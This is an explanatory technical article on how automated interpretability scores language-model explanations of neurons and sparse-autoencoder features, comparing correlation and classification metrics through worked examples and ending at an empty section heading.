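# What correlation-based metrics reward and hide when grading interpretability explanations

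## How an explanation of a feature is turned into a score

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe in words what the internal parts of another neural network respond to. A network computes many thousands of numbers as it processes an input. A person can study only a few of them by hand, so researchers have a language model write a short explanation of each number, such as "words for pets", and then test the explanation by using it to predict when the number will be high. The score measures how good the predictions are.

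### Neurons, SAE features and probes

A neuron is the basic computing unit of a network, which weighs and adds up numbers from the previous layer and outputs one number, its activation. Neurons are hard to describe because many respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

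Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get round this. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of many fixed directions. A training penalty keeps most of the directions switched off at any moment. Each direction corresponds to one SAE feature, and the feature's activation is the amount of that direction in the sum. The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. To build a probe, a researcher instead picks a concept, collects labelled examples of it, and trains a classifier to recognise it from the model's internal state. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats neurons, SAE features and linear probes alike, since each gives a single number for each input, and "feature" is a convenient name for all of them.

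SAE features are rarely active. A feature's firing rate is the fraction of tokens (words or pieces of words) on which it is active, and the average rate in a dictionary equals the average number of features active per token divided by the total number of features. The SAEs released with *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) for Google's Gemma 3 models have between about 16,000 and a million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active per token, so average firing rates run from just under one token in 100 down to about one in 100,000. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports on dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, so even in the smallest dictionary the average feature fired on fewer than three tokens in 10,000. In the largest,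 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Bricken and colleagues give one token in a thousand to one in a million as the typical range for their features.

### Explain, simulate, score

OpenAI introduced the usual three-step procedure in 2023, using GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons and score the explanations. Suppose an SAE feature is active on words for household pets, but nobody knows this yet.

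To explain a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record the feature's activations, and show some of the texts, with the activations, to a language model called the explainer. The choice of texts affects the explanation. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) recounts that OpenAI ran 50,000 texts and took the 20 with the highest activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations written from the strongest examples alone tend to be concise and fit those examples, but miss much of what else activates the feature. Sampling evenly from every tenth of the activation range can instead make the explanation too broad to be useful. Suppose the explainer returns "words for animals", which is close but wrong.

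*Simulate.* A second language model, the simulator, receives this explanation and a fresh text without the activations. It predicts the activation on each token, often as a whole number on a short scale (0 to 9 in the work of Bricken and colleagues). For an eight-token sentence the invented result might be:

| | The | dog | and | the | cat | ignored | the | bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
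| True activation, *a* | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction, *c* | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The standard simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two rows. The true activations have a mean of 1.5 and the predictions a mean of 2.5. Subtracting each mean from its row, multiplying the rows entry by entry, and adding the products gives 58. The squared deviations add up to 62 for *a* and 86 for *c*. The score is 58 / √(62 × 86), or 0.79, even though the simulator predicted a strong activation on "bear", where there was none.

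A real evaluation uses many texts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) explains that OpenAI's released code pools the tokens of all the texts into one long pair of lists and computes a single correlation, rather than averaging a separate correlation for each text. The score therefore reflects differences between whole texts as well as differences between tokens.

Researchers use such scores to filter out bad explanations, to tune the models that write explanations, and, by averaging over many features, to compare dictionaries. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes the scores as the main tool for judging how interpretable SAE features are. Safety claims also depend on them. Templeton and colleagues reported features related to deception and power-seeking, and anyone who wants to monitor a model through such a feature needs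 its label to be right.

The score covers only what activates a feature, not what the feature does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might make a capital letter more likely, or it might count sentences, and the explanation "full stops" would earn the same score in both cases.

### Ten ways to compare the two lists

Pearson correlation is one of many possible metrics. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that almost all published evaluations, including those that use images and human raters, compute a score from the same two lists, the true activations *a* and the predictions *c*, with one entry per token, text or image. They put 18 metrics into this form and later tested them with deliberately wrong labels.

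Some metrics require yes/no values instead of strengths. For an SAE feature, the natural threshold is zero. Neuron activations are rarely exactly zero, so Oikarinen and colleagues count a top fraction of them, such as the highest 5%, as active. Every entry then falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP, active and predicted active), false positives (FP, inactive but predicted active), false negatives (FN, active but predicted inactive) and true negatives (TN, inactive and predicted inactive). In the example sentence, "dog" and "cat" are true positives, "bear" is a false positive, and the other five tokens are true negatives.

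In the table, ā and c̄ are the means of the two lists, and the last column gives the value for the example sentence.

| Metric | Formula | Reading | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, *r* | Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²] | How closely the points (cᵢ, aᵢ) follow a straight line | 0.79 |
| Spearman correlation, *ρ* | Pearson *r* on the ranks of *a* and *c*, with tied entries sharing their average rank | How far the two lists agree on the order of the entries | 0.82 |
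| Cosine similarity | Σaᵢcᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² · Σcᵢ²) | Pearson *r* without subtracting the means | 0.84 |
| Explained variance, *R*² | 1 − Σ(aᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)² | How much smaller the squared error is than if every prediction were ā | 0.35 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Of the entries that match the explanation, the share that activate the feature | 0.67 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Of the entries that activate the feature, the share that match the explanation | 1.00 |
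| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | The harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.80 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | The overlap of the two sets as a share of everything in either | 0.67 |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUROC) | Share of (active, inactive) pairs in which *c* is higher for the active entry, ties counting half | The chance that a random active entry outranks a random inactive one | 0.96 |
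| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | Σₖ(Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁)Pₖ, with Pₖ and Rₖ the precision and recall when the *k*-th highest distinct value of *c* is the cut-off | Average precision as the cut-off comes down and recall rises | 0.83 |

The same explanation and sentence can therefore score anywhere from 0.35 to 1, depending on the metric. The lowest score comes from *R*², the only one of the ten metrics that compares the predicted values directly with the actual activations. Doubling every prediction lowers *R*² to −3.4 but leaves the Pearson correlation, *r*, at 0.79. As Chen states, multiplying all the predictions by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change Pearson correlation. OpenAI's calibration step, a linear fit from the simulator's scale to the neuron's, therefore does not change the correlation score if the fitted slope is positive. *R*² computed after the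 best such fit equals *r*², here 0.63. Cosine similarity also stays the same when the predictions are multiplied by a positive number, but adding 5 to each one lowers it from 0.84 to 0.71.

F1 and IoU always rank explanations in the same order, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

Papers differ in which quantity they call precision and which they call recall. The definitions in the table treat the explanation as a predictor of the feature. Other researchers treat the feature as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two terms. Bricken and colleagues instead use "specificity" to mean that the concept is usually present when the feature is active (recall in the table) and "sensitivity" to mean that the feature is usually active when the concept is present (precision in the table). They value Pearson correlation because it measures both together and also takes the size of the activations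 into account.

Three simpler measures also appear in the literature. Accuracy is the share of all entries that the explanation predicts correctly, which is 7 of 8 in the example. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of active entries predicted active and the share of inactive entries predicted inactive. The mean activation difference is the average activation where the explanation applies minus the average where it does not.

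The pet feature is active on a quarter of the tokens in this sentence. Some of these measures behave quite differently at the firing rates of real SAE features.

### The metric, the predictions and the examples

A score alone does not show whether an explanation is good or bad, because it also depends on which simulator made the predictions and which texts went into the lists. For example, if a second simulator is given the same explanation, "words for animals", but predicts 2 instead of 6 for the bear, the Pearson score rises from 0.79 to 0.96.

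The first simulator's score depends on which sentence is added to the test. If the new sentence is "The train was late again because of snow", and both lists are zero throughout, the pooled correlation is 0.82. If it is "The wolf and the fox avoided the road", and the simulator predicts 6 for each animal while the feature stays at zero, the correlation drops to 0.63. The sentence about the wolf and the fox is the more useful test because it contains words for which "animals" and "pets" give different predictions.

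In published work, the predictions come from several sources. Human raters can judge whether a concept is present in an image, in which case *c* is the share of raters who said yes. Labelled datasets already contain the answers. Some researchers have a generative model produce new inputs that fit the explanation and treat everything else as a non-match. With language models, the main alternative to simulation is a pair of yes/no tests that Paulo and colleagues introduced. In detection, a model reads the explanation and a text and judges whether the text fits. In fuzzing, the model judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit. Both tests take less compute than predicting a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that they lose little information, because most of the variance in a feature that is almost always zero comes from whether it is on or off. The scoring of these tests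 also varies, with Chen using balanced accuracy and van der Ben and colleagues using AUROC.

Choosing examples is hardest for rare features. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, fifty random 64-token texts will together contain an average of about a third of an active token. Usually *a* will then be all zeros, and Pearson correlation will be undefined because its formula divides by zero. OpenAI addressed this with top-and-random sampling, which mixes the texts that activate the feature most strongly with randomly drawn ones. It became standard because it gives a usable number from few texts. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that it also introduces bias, since strong activations are far more common in the test than in ordinary text.

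### Too broad and too narrow

EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, calls an explanation too broad if it covers inputs that do not activate the feature, and too narrow if it leaves out inputs that do. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate both failures with an imaginary "pet" neuron and six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active only on the first three. Four candidate explanations score as follows.

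| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

"Pet" and "animal" get the same recall, because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Pet" also has the same precision as "dog" and "cat", because every dog and every cat activates the neuron. Of the three metrics, only IoU scores the correct explanation, "pet", above all the others.

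Realistic errors fit the same pattern. An explanation is too narrow if it covers only one of several unrelated things that a neuron responds to. The explanation "birds" is too broad for a neuron that is active only on flying birds.

IoU still depends on which images are used. Adding three more wild animals to the six lowers the IoU of "animal" from 0.50 to 0.33 but leaves "dog" at 0.67. If the set contains only the three images that activate the neuron, "animal" scores a perfect 1 on all three metrics, as does "pet".

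## One rare feature scored by hand with each metric

We can see what each metric rewards by scoring an invented feature whose correct explanation we know. In a text of 100,000 tokens, this SAE feature is active on 100, a firing rate of one in a thousand. It again responds to household pets: 50 of its tokens refer to dogs, 40 to cats and 10 to hamsters. It stays at zero on the text's 100 words for other animals and 900 words for people and plants.

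The correct explanation is "pets". "Animals" is too broad, with 100 false positives, and "living things" is broader still, with 1,000. "Dogs" and "hamsters" are too narrow. We assume a simulator that applies every explanation without mistakes, predicting 1 for tokens that match and 0 for the rest.

The table scores these explanations under several conditions. "On/off" means the feature has the value 1 on every pet token. "Strong hamsters" means it has the value 10 on the hamster tokens and 1 on the other 90. "Noise" means the inactive tokens have random values around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01, instead of exact zeros. When the predictions are rescaled or shifted, the cut-off for a predicted "yes" moves with them.

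| Condition and explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC | AUPRC | *r* | *ρ* | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On/off, "pets" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| On/off, "animals" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.001 |
| On/off, "dogs" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| On/off, "living things" | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.995 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −9.01 |
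| Strong hamsters, "hamsters" | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Strong hamsters, "pets" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Noise, "pets" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.055 | 0.91 |
| On/off, "pets", predictions × 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −80.1 |
| On/off, "pets", predictions + 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −25,024 |
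| On/off, 0 predicted everywhere | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.001 | undefined | undefined | −0.001 |
| On/off, "animals", 25 top and 25 random tokens (97.5% of draws) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

### False positives and misses

"Animals" is too broad, since half of the tokens that match it do not activate the feature. "Dogs" is too narrow and misses half of the tokens that activate the feature. Both explanations get a Pearson correlation of 0.71 and an F1 of 0.67, so a reader can't tell from either score whether an explanation is too broad or too narrow.

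The reason lies in what Pearson correlation becomes when both lists contain only zeros and ones. With *N* tokens in all, the covariance of the two lists is TP/*N* − (TP + FP)(TP + FN)/*N*², which simplifies to (TP × TN − FP × FN)/*N*². A yes/no list with *m* ones has variance *m*(*N* − *m*)/*N*². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

*r* = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

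Statisticians call this the phi coefficient, and machine-learning researchers call it the Matthews correlation coefficient. Dividing the top and the bottom by TN turns it into

*r* = (TP − FP × FN/TN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(1 + FP/TN)(1 + FN/TN)].

For a rare feature, TN is very large, so if there are also few mistakes, every fraction with TN in the denominator is close to zero. The formula then reduces to approximately TP / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)], which equals √(precision × recall). For "animals", the exact value is 0.7068 and the approximation gives √(0.5 × 1) = 0.7071. For "dogs", the exact value is 0.7069.

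Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proved this limit for object detection, where a detector correctly ignores a practically unlimited number of possible boxes in an image. A later version adds a computer-checked proof and credits ecologists with noticing the relationship earlier. They wanted a measure of how often two meadow flowers grow together that would not change if the survey also covered swamps and cities. Pearson correlation behaves in nearly the same way for rare features, so another 100,000 tokens about tax law, with no animals in them, would leave the score of "animals" almost unchanged.

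The approximation is poor for common features. In the earlier eight-token sentence about the dog, the cat and the bear, the feature was active on a quarter of the tokens. With both lists reduced to yes/no values, the exact correlation is 0.75, but the approximation gives 0.82. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives an exact formula that also uses specificity, the share of inactive tokens that the explanation correctly leaves out, and negative predictive value, the share of left-out tokens that are inactive. The correlation is the square root of the product of precision, recall, specificity and negative predictive value, minus the square root of the product of the four corresponding error rates. For a rare feature and a reasonably narrow explanation, specificity and negative predictive value are close to 1 and the second term is close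 to 0, so the approximation is accurate.

The approximation is the geometric mean of precision and recall. It is never smaller than F1, their harmonic mean, and the gap widens as the errors become more one-sided. "Living things" has a precision of only 0.09, because 1,000 of its 1,100 matches are wrong, but its *r* is 0.30 and its F1 is 0.17. An explanation with balanced errors (71 correct matches, 29 false positives and 29 misses) gets 0.71 on both. Pearson correlation therefore scores it the same as "animals" and "dogs", although F1 puts it slightly ahead.

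An explanation's breadth also limits its correlation. *smartcor* (2026), a paper on choosing between correlation methods, notes that the phi coefficient cannot reach 1 when one yes/no list has more yeses than the other. For rare features the maximum is about √(smaller count / larger count). "Animals" matches 200 tokens and the feature is active on 100, so no explanation with 200 matches could score above 0.71. An explanation that matches one token in 20 cannot score above 0.14 for this feature, even if it covers every pet.

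In this example, AUROC penalizes missed active tokens much more than false positives. Under "animals", each active token has a higher prediction than 99,800 of the 99,900 inactive tokens and ties with the other 100. Ties count half, so the loss is 0.5 × 100/99,900, or about 0.0005. "Living things" has ten times as many false positives and loses about 0.005. Under "dogs", half of the active tokens get a prediction of 0 and tie with all 99,900 inactive tokens, which lowers the score to 0.75. For yes/no predictions, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

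The mean activation difference has the opposite weakness and barely penalizes an explanation for being too narrow. The average activation is 1 on tokens that match "dogs" and 0.0005 on all other tokens, so the difference is 0.9995, almost the same as for the correct explanation. For "animals" it is 0.5. AUROC ranks "animals" above "dogs", while the mean activation difference reverses the order.

"Dogs" also scores higher on *R*², but for a different reason. *R*² adds up squared errors, and "dogs" makes 50 errors where "animals" makes 100. A simulator that predicted 0 for every token would also make 100 errors, so "animals" gets the same *R*² as no explanation.

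### How firing rate changes the scores

Let *p* be the feature's firing rate, and let the explanation, like "animals", match every active token and an equal number of inactive ones. Precision, recall, F1, IoU and AUPRC do not change with *p*. Accuracy is 1 − *p*, and AUROC is 1 − *p*/(2(1 − *p*)). Oikarinen and colleagues derived how far accuracy and balanced accuracy fall below 1 in this way for an idealised on/off neuron. If the feature is active on a quarter of all tokens, the explanation has an accuracy of 0.75 and an AUROC of 0.83, but at one token in a thousand these rise to 0.999 and 0.9995.

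Pearson correlation for the same explanation is √[(1 − 2*p*)/(2(1 − *p*))]. It rises from 0.58 when the firing rate *p* is one in four to 0.67 when it is one in ten, and levels off near 0.71. Doubling the number of matches therefore lowers the score however rare the feature is.

If an explanation, like "dogs", misses half of the active tokens and has no false positives, its AUROC is 0.75 at every firing rate. Its accuracy is 1 − *p*/2, so this mistake also barely lowers accuracy when the feature is rare. The mean activation difference falls by *p*/(2 − *p*), which also approaches zero as *p* does.

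These formulas assume that a rarer feature has proportionally fewer false positives. A simulator may instead make mistakes at a fixed rate per token. Suppose it marks every active token but also marks one inactive token in a thousand. For a feature that fires on 1% of tokens, *r* is 0.95. At 0.1% it is 0.71, and at 0.001% it is only 0.10, because false positives then outnumber correct matches by about a hundred to one. AUROC is 0.9995 in each case.

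This matters when researchers compare dictionaries, because features in larger dictionaries usually fire less often. With this simulator, the larger dictionary's features would get a lower average correlation on ordinary text even if their explanations were equally good. Comparing features with similar firing rates avoids the problem.

### A few strong activations

If the feature instead has the value 10 on the ten hamster tokens and 1 on the tokens for dogs and cats, the explanation "hamsters" has a Pearson correlation of 0.96, even though it misses 90% of the active tokens. The explanation "pets", which covers exactly the 100 active tokens, has a correlation of 0.58.

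Pearson correlation works with squared deviations from the mean, and the mean here is only 0.0019. Each hamster token contributes about 100 to the sum of squares, and each dog or cat token contributes about 1. The ten hamster tokens thus supply 1,000 of a total of 1,090, or 92%. For a rare feature, a yes/no explanation that marks *k* tokens with a mean activation of *m* gets roughly

*r* ≈ *m*√*k* / √(Σ*aᵢ*²).

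"Hamsters" has *k* = 10 and *m* = 10, which gives 31.6/33.0, or 0.96. "Pets" has *k* = 100 but an average *m* of only 1.9, which gives 19/33.0, or 0.58.

"Hamsters" would still have a slightly higher correlation than "pets" if it also matched 17 tokens on which the feature is inactive. Its precision would then be 37% and its recall 10%, but its correlation would be 0.583, compared with 0.575 for "pets".

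Chen derived a formula for a simulator that predicts activity only on the centre token of each text, and it also applies to any yes/no prediction that marks exactly the active tokens. The score is √[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + κ²)], where κ is the standard deviation of the active values divided by their mean. Here the standard deviation is 2.7 and the mean is 1.9, so κ is 1.42 and the formula again gives 0.58. If all active values are equal, κ is 0 and the score is 1. An explanation that identifies every active token correctly but does not predict activation strength therefore scores lower when the active values are more unequal.

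A simulator that predicted 10 for hamsters and 1 for other pets would get a perfect correlation. It could do so only if the explanation included the difference, for example "pets, above all hamsters", and the simulator turned those words into suitable numbers.

Spearman correlation reverses the order, with 0.32 for "hamsters" and nearly 1 for "pets". Once values are converted to ranks, the hamster tokens have an average rank of 99,995.5, the dog and cat tokens 99,945.5, and the inactive tokens 49,950.5. The hamster tokens rank only slightly above the dog and cat tokens, and both groups rank far above the inactive ones. As a result, missing the 90 weaker tokens lowers the score much more than failing to predict that the feature activates more strongly on hamsters. For an explanation without false positives, Spearman correlation in this setting is close to the square root of recall.

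People usually choose Spearman correlation because it is robust to outliers, but a feature's strongest activations may be exactly what an explanation should describe. *smartcor* recommends ranks as a protection against extreme values. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats a feature's low activations as noisier and less important than its high ones. Its tool ranks features only by whether they activate, which the paper lists as a limitation. If the weak activations on dogs and cats are mostly noise, "hamsters" is the more useful explanation, though it would be a poor one for someone who wanted to know every case in which the feature might fire.

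Yes/no metrics also require this choice, because someone has to set the threshold for "active". With a threshold of zero, "hamsters" has an F1 of 0.18 and "pets" has 1. With a threshold of 5, the dog and cat tokens count as inactive, so the two scores swap.

### Ranks, ties and near-zero noise

Now suppose the feature is an ordinary neuron whose values on inactive tokens are tiny, all different, and unrelated to pets. The explanation "pets" still separates active tokens from inactive ones perfectly, but its Spearman correlation drops from 1 to 0.055.

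To see why, replace each token's rank by its position *U* on a scale from 0 to 1. With no ties, *U* is spread evenly over the scale, with a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. The prediction *c* is 1 for the top fraction *p* of tokens and 0 for the rest, so it has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). The average position of the active tokens is 1 − *p*/2. The covariance is therefore *p*(1 − *p*/2) − *p*/2, which equals *p*(1 − *p*)/2. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

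*ρ* = [*p*(1 − *p*)/2] / √[*p*(1 − *p*)/12] = √(3*p*(1 − *p*)).

A perfect yes/no explanation gets a rank correlation of 0.055 at *p* = 0.001 and only 0.87 at *p* = 0.5, where the correlation is highest. Most of the variation in the ranks comes from the order of the inactive tokens, which "pets" does not predict.

An explanation of the noise can therefore score higher than an explanation of the feature. If a vague explanation matches 10% of all tokens, and those tokens lie on average at the 60th percentile of activation instead of the 50th, its Spearman correlation is about 0.12. This is twice the correlation of "pets", even if the vague explanation matches no pets.

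Pearson correlation is less sensitive to this noise, though not immune. If the active value is 1 and the inactive values have a standard deviation of σ around zero, "pets" gets *r* = √[*p*/(*p* + σ²)]. Raising σ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers *r* from 0.95 to 0.30, because the 99,900 small squared deviations then add up to ten times as much as the 100 large ones.

SAE features avoid this problem because their inactive values are exactly zero, so all 99,900 inactive tokens tie. The usual definition of Spearman correlation gives tied tokens the same average rank. If the predictions are also yes/no values, each list of ranks contains only two distinct values, as the original list did. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, proves that Spearman and Pearson correlation are equal in this case, which is why the two columns agree for the first four explanations in the table.

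The advantage depends on how the software handles ties. If it gives tied tokens separate ranks in a random order, a perfect explanation of an on/off feature gets an average Spearman correlation of only 3*p*(1 − *p*), or 0.003. The simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues seem to have handled ties in a similar way. For an on/off neuron active on one input in a thousand, deleting half of the labels lowered Pearson correlation by 0.147 and Spearman correlation by 0.0006, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two losses would have been the same if tied inputs had each received their average rank.

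Some statisticians leave ties uncorrected on purpose. In *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data*, Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025) calculated the maximum of this uncorrected correlation when both lists contain many zeros. If the non-zero values are all different, the maximum is 1 − *z*³, where *z* is the larger of the two shares of zeros. With 99.9% zeros, that is again 0.003. In their data on 40,284 Spanish insurance customers, 94% had made no motor claims and 91% no home claims, and the correlation between the two could not exceed about 0.17. They recommend comparing such a correlation with the range it can attain.

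The simulator can also break the ties. Some simulators return the average of all the numbers on the scale, weighted by the probability the language model assigns to each, instead of a whole number. Chen used an open model this way. The predictions for inactive tokens may then be tiny but all different. The derivation also holds with the two lists swapped, so an explanation that ranks every active token above every inactive one can score 0.055 even for an SAE feature with exact zeros. Rounding the predictions to whole numbers would restore most of the ties.

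### Scale, offset and constant predictions

The simulator's scale and offset do not affect Pearson correlation. If each prediction *c* becomes α*c* + β, with α > 0, the mean becomes αc̄ + β. Subtracting the mean removes β and leaves each deviation multiplied by α. The numerator and denominator of *r* are therefore both multiplied by α, which cancels.

*R*² does penalize errors in scale and offset. If the simulator predicts 10 instead of 1 for each pet token, it makes 100 errors of 9, and *R*² falls from 1 to −80. If it instead adds 5 to every correct prediction, it makes an error of 5 on each of the 100,000 tokens, and *R*² falls to −25,024. In both cases, the explanation is still "pets", and the predictions still separate pet tokens from the others perfectly.

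A linear fit removes the problem. If *S*ₐₐ and *S*꜀꜀ are the sums of squared deviations of *a* and *c*, and *S*ₐ꜀ is the sum of the products of their deviations, then the slope that minimises the squared error is *S*ₐ꜀/*S*꜀꜀. The remaining error is *S*ₐₐ − *S*ₐ꜀²/*S*꜀꜀, which equals *S*ₐₐ(1 − *r*²), so *R*² after the fit equals *r*². For "animals" the best fit predicts 0.5 for each match, since half of the matches are active, and *R*² rises from −0.001 to 0.50. The fit also hides the sign of *r*, so an explanation whose predictions are systematically backwards, with an *r* of −0.71, would get the same 0.50 from a fit with a negative slope.

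Scale does matter when measuring how accurately an SAE reconstructs a model's internal state, because a reconstruction ten times too large would be useless as a replacement for the original. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, uses *R*² for this measurement. A text explanation does not usually specify a particular number, so a metric that ignores scale is a fairer way to grade it.

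Pearson correlation stays the same only under linear changes. Chen gives the example of a feature with the values 0, 1 and 2 and a simulator that predicts their squares, 0, 1 and 4. The order is right, so Spearman correlation is 1, but Pearson correlation is 0.96. The drop can be larger for a rare feature. In the case with strong hamsters, a simulator that predicted 10 for hamsters and 5 for dogs and cats would put every pet in the right order but get an *r* of 0.77.

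For on/off lists, cosine similarity equals √(precision × recall) exactly, so for a rare feature it gives the same values as Pearson correlation until a constant is added. Adding 5 to the predictions for "pets" lowers cosine similarity from 1 to 0.04, a much larger drop than in the eight-token sentence. Oikarinen and colleagues found that adding 1 to a set of neurons' activations similarly ruined cosine similarity's ability to identify the correct explanations. They regard this as a flaw because the next layer can absorb a neuron's average activation into its own constants, so the average has no functional importance.

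Pearson correlation is undefined when the predictions are constant, just as it is when the sample has no active tokens. *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a paper on baselines for yes/no predictions, states that in the on/off case both the predictions and the true values must include at least one yes and one no. An explanation that fits every token, such as "text", fails this condition, as does one that the simulator matches to no token in the sample.

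Correlation is undefined when an explanation produces constant predictions, so researchers have to decide how to count that explanation. Suppose 10 of 50 explanations produce constant predictions and the other 40 have an average correlation of 0.40. Leaving out the 10 gives an average of 0.40, while counting them as zero gives 0.32. Leaving them out rewards a method for producing explanations so vague or so wrong that the metric cannot score them.

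### Fifty tokens instead of 100,000

Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version of top-and-random sampling with 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. We can apply the same sample sizes to the on/off pet feature and the explanation "animals".

All 25 top tokens are pets, and "animals" matches them. False positives can therefore appear only among the 25 random tokens, each of which has a one in a thousand chance of being one. The probability of drawing none is 0.999²⁵, or 97.5%. When that happens, the predictions agree with the activations on all 50 tokens, and "animals" scores 1 on every metric in the table, including the ones that detected its false positives on the full text. With one false positive, *r* falls only to 0.96.

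"Living things" also does well. Its correlation averages 0.99, compared with 0.30 on the full text, because about 78% of draws contain none of its 1,000 false positives. The correlation for "dogs" drops from 0.71 to about 0.58, because it misses about half of the 25 top tokens, which now make up a quarter of the sample. On the full text, "animals" and "dogs" were level and "living things" was far behind. In the sample, the two broad explanations score almost perfectly, and only the narrow one is penalized for its errors.

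Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a researcher can correct for the uneven sampling. The natural correction weights each token by the number of tokens it represents, which is 4 for each of the 25 top tokens and 3,996 for each inactive random token. If the sample contains no false positives, as happens in 97.5% of draws, "Animals" still scores 1. If it contains one, that token counts as 3,996 false positives and the score falls to 0.15. Neither score is near the true value of 0.71. A researcher would need about 3,000 random tokens to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one false positive.

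A different choice of 50 tokens works much better. Since *r* is close to √(precision × recall) for a rare on/off feature, a grader can estimate recall from 25 active tokens and precision from 25 tokens that match the explanation. For "animals", the recall estimate is always 1. The precision estimate averages 0.5, since half of the matching tokens are false positives, and the resulting correlation lies between 0.57 and 0.82 in more than 95% of draws. Finding the matching tokens is difficult, because it requires reading the full text and deciding which words refer to animals. A simple method such as a keyword search could do that for "animals", but not for an explanation that depends on context.

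## OpenAI's scores for GPT-2 neurons and an audit of the best ones

In May 2023, OpenAI published the first large collection of simulation scores in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 wrote and graded an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Later that year, a group based mainly at Stanford tested 300 of the highest-scoring explanations on new sentences. On average, more than a third of the words that fitted an explanation did not activate its neuron, and half of the words that activated the neuron did not fit the explanation.

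### Explaining and simulating 307,200 neurons

GPT-4 wrote each explanation from texts that activated the neuron strongly. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports five excerpts of 64 tokens each, whereas Atkinson and Feucht mention 20 texts. Both can be right if GPT-4 received five texts from a pool of 20. The team also tried random texts, but the most strongly activating ones worked better. GPT-4 received each token with the neuron's activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10.

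To simulate the neuron, GPT-4 received the explanation and another text. The researchers told it that the neuron responds to one particular thing and that most activations would be 0. Asking about each token separately would have been slow, so they wrote the whole text once, with the word "unknown" after each token. At each "unknown", they read the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to the numbers 0 to 10 and used the weighted average as the prediction. For example, a 10% chance of 0, a 70% chance of 1 and a 20% chance of 2 give a prediction of 1.1.

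Simulation is expensive even with this shortcut. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, using the open model Llama 70B as the simulator, costs about $3,600 with the shortcut and $18,700 without it. OpenAI used far fewer texts per neuron. The random-only score used five random excerpts, and the top-and-random score added five that activated the neuron strongly. A top-and-random score is a single Pearson correlation over all 640 tokens in the ten excerpts.

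Random-only scoring better measures how well an explanation predicts a neuron on ordinary text, but small random samples contain too few active tokens. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which no short explanation could cover. Atkinson and Feucht explain that the team used top-and-random scoring to find out whether the method would work if researchers solved that problem.

Some later researchers reported several scores side by side. *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares SAE features with neurons and random directions using top-and-random, top-only and random-only scores, so readers can see how much the comparison depends on the choice of texts.

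### Correlation in place of ablation

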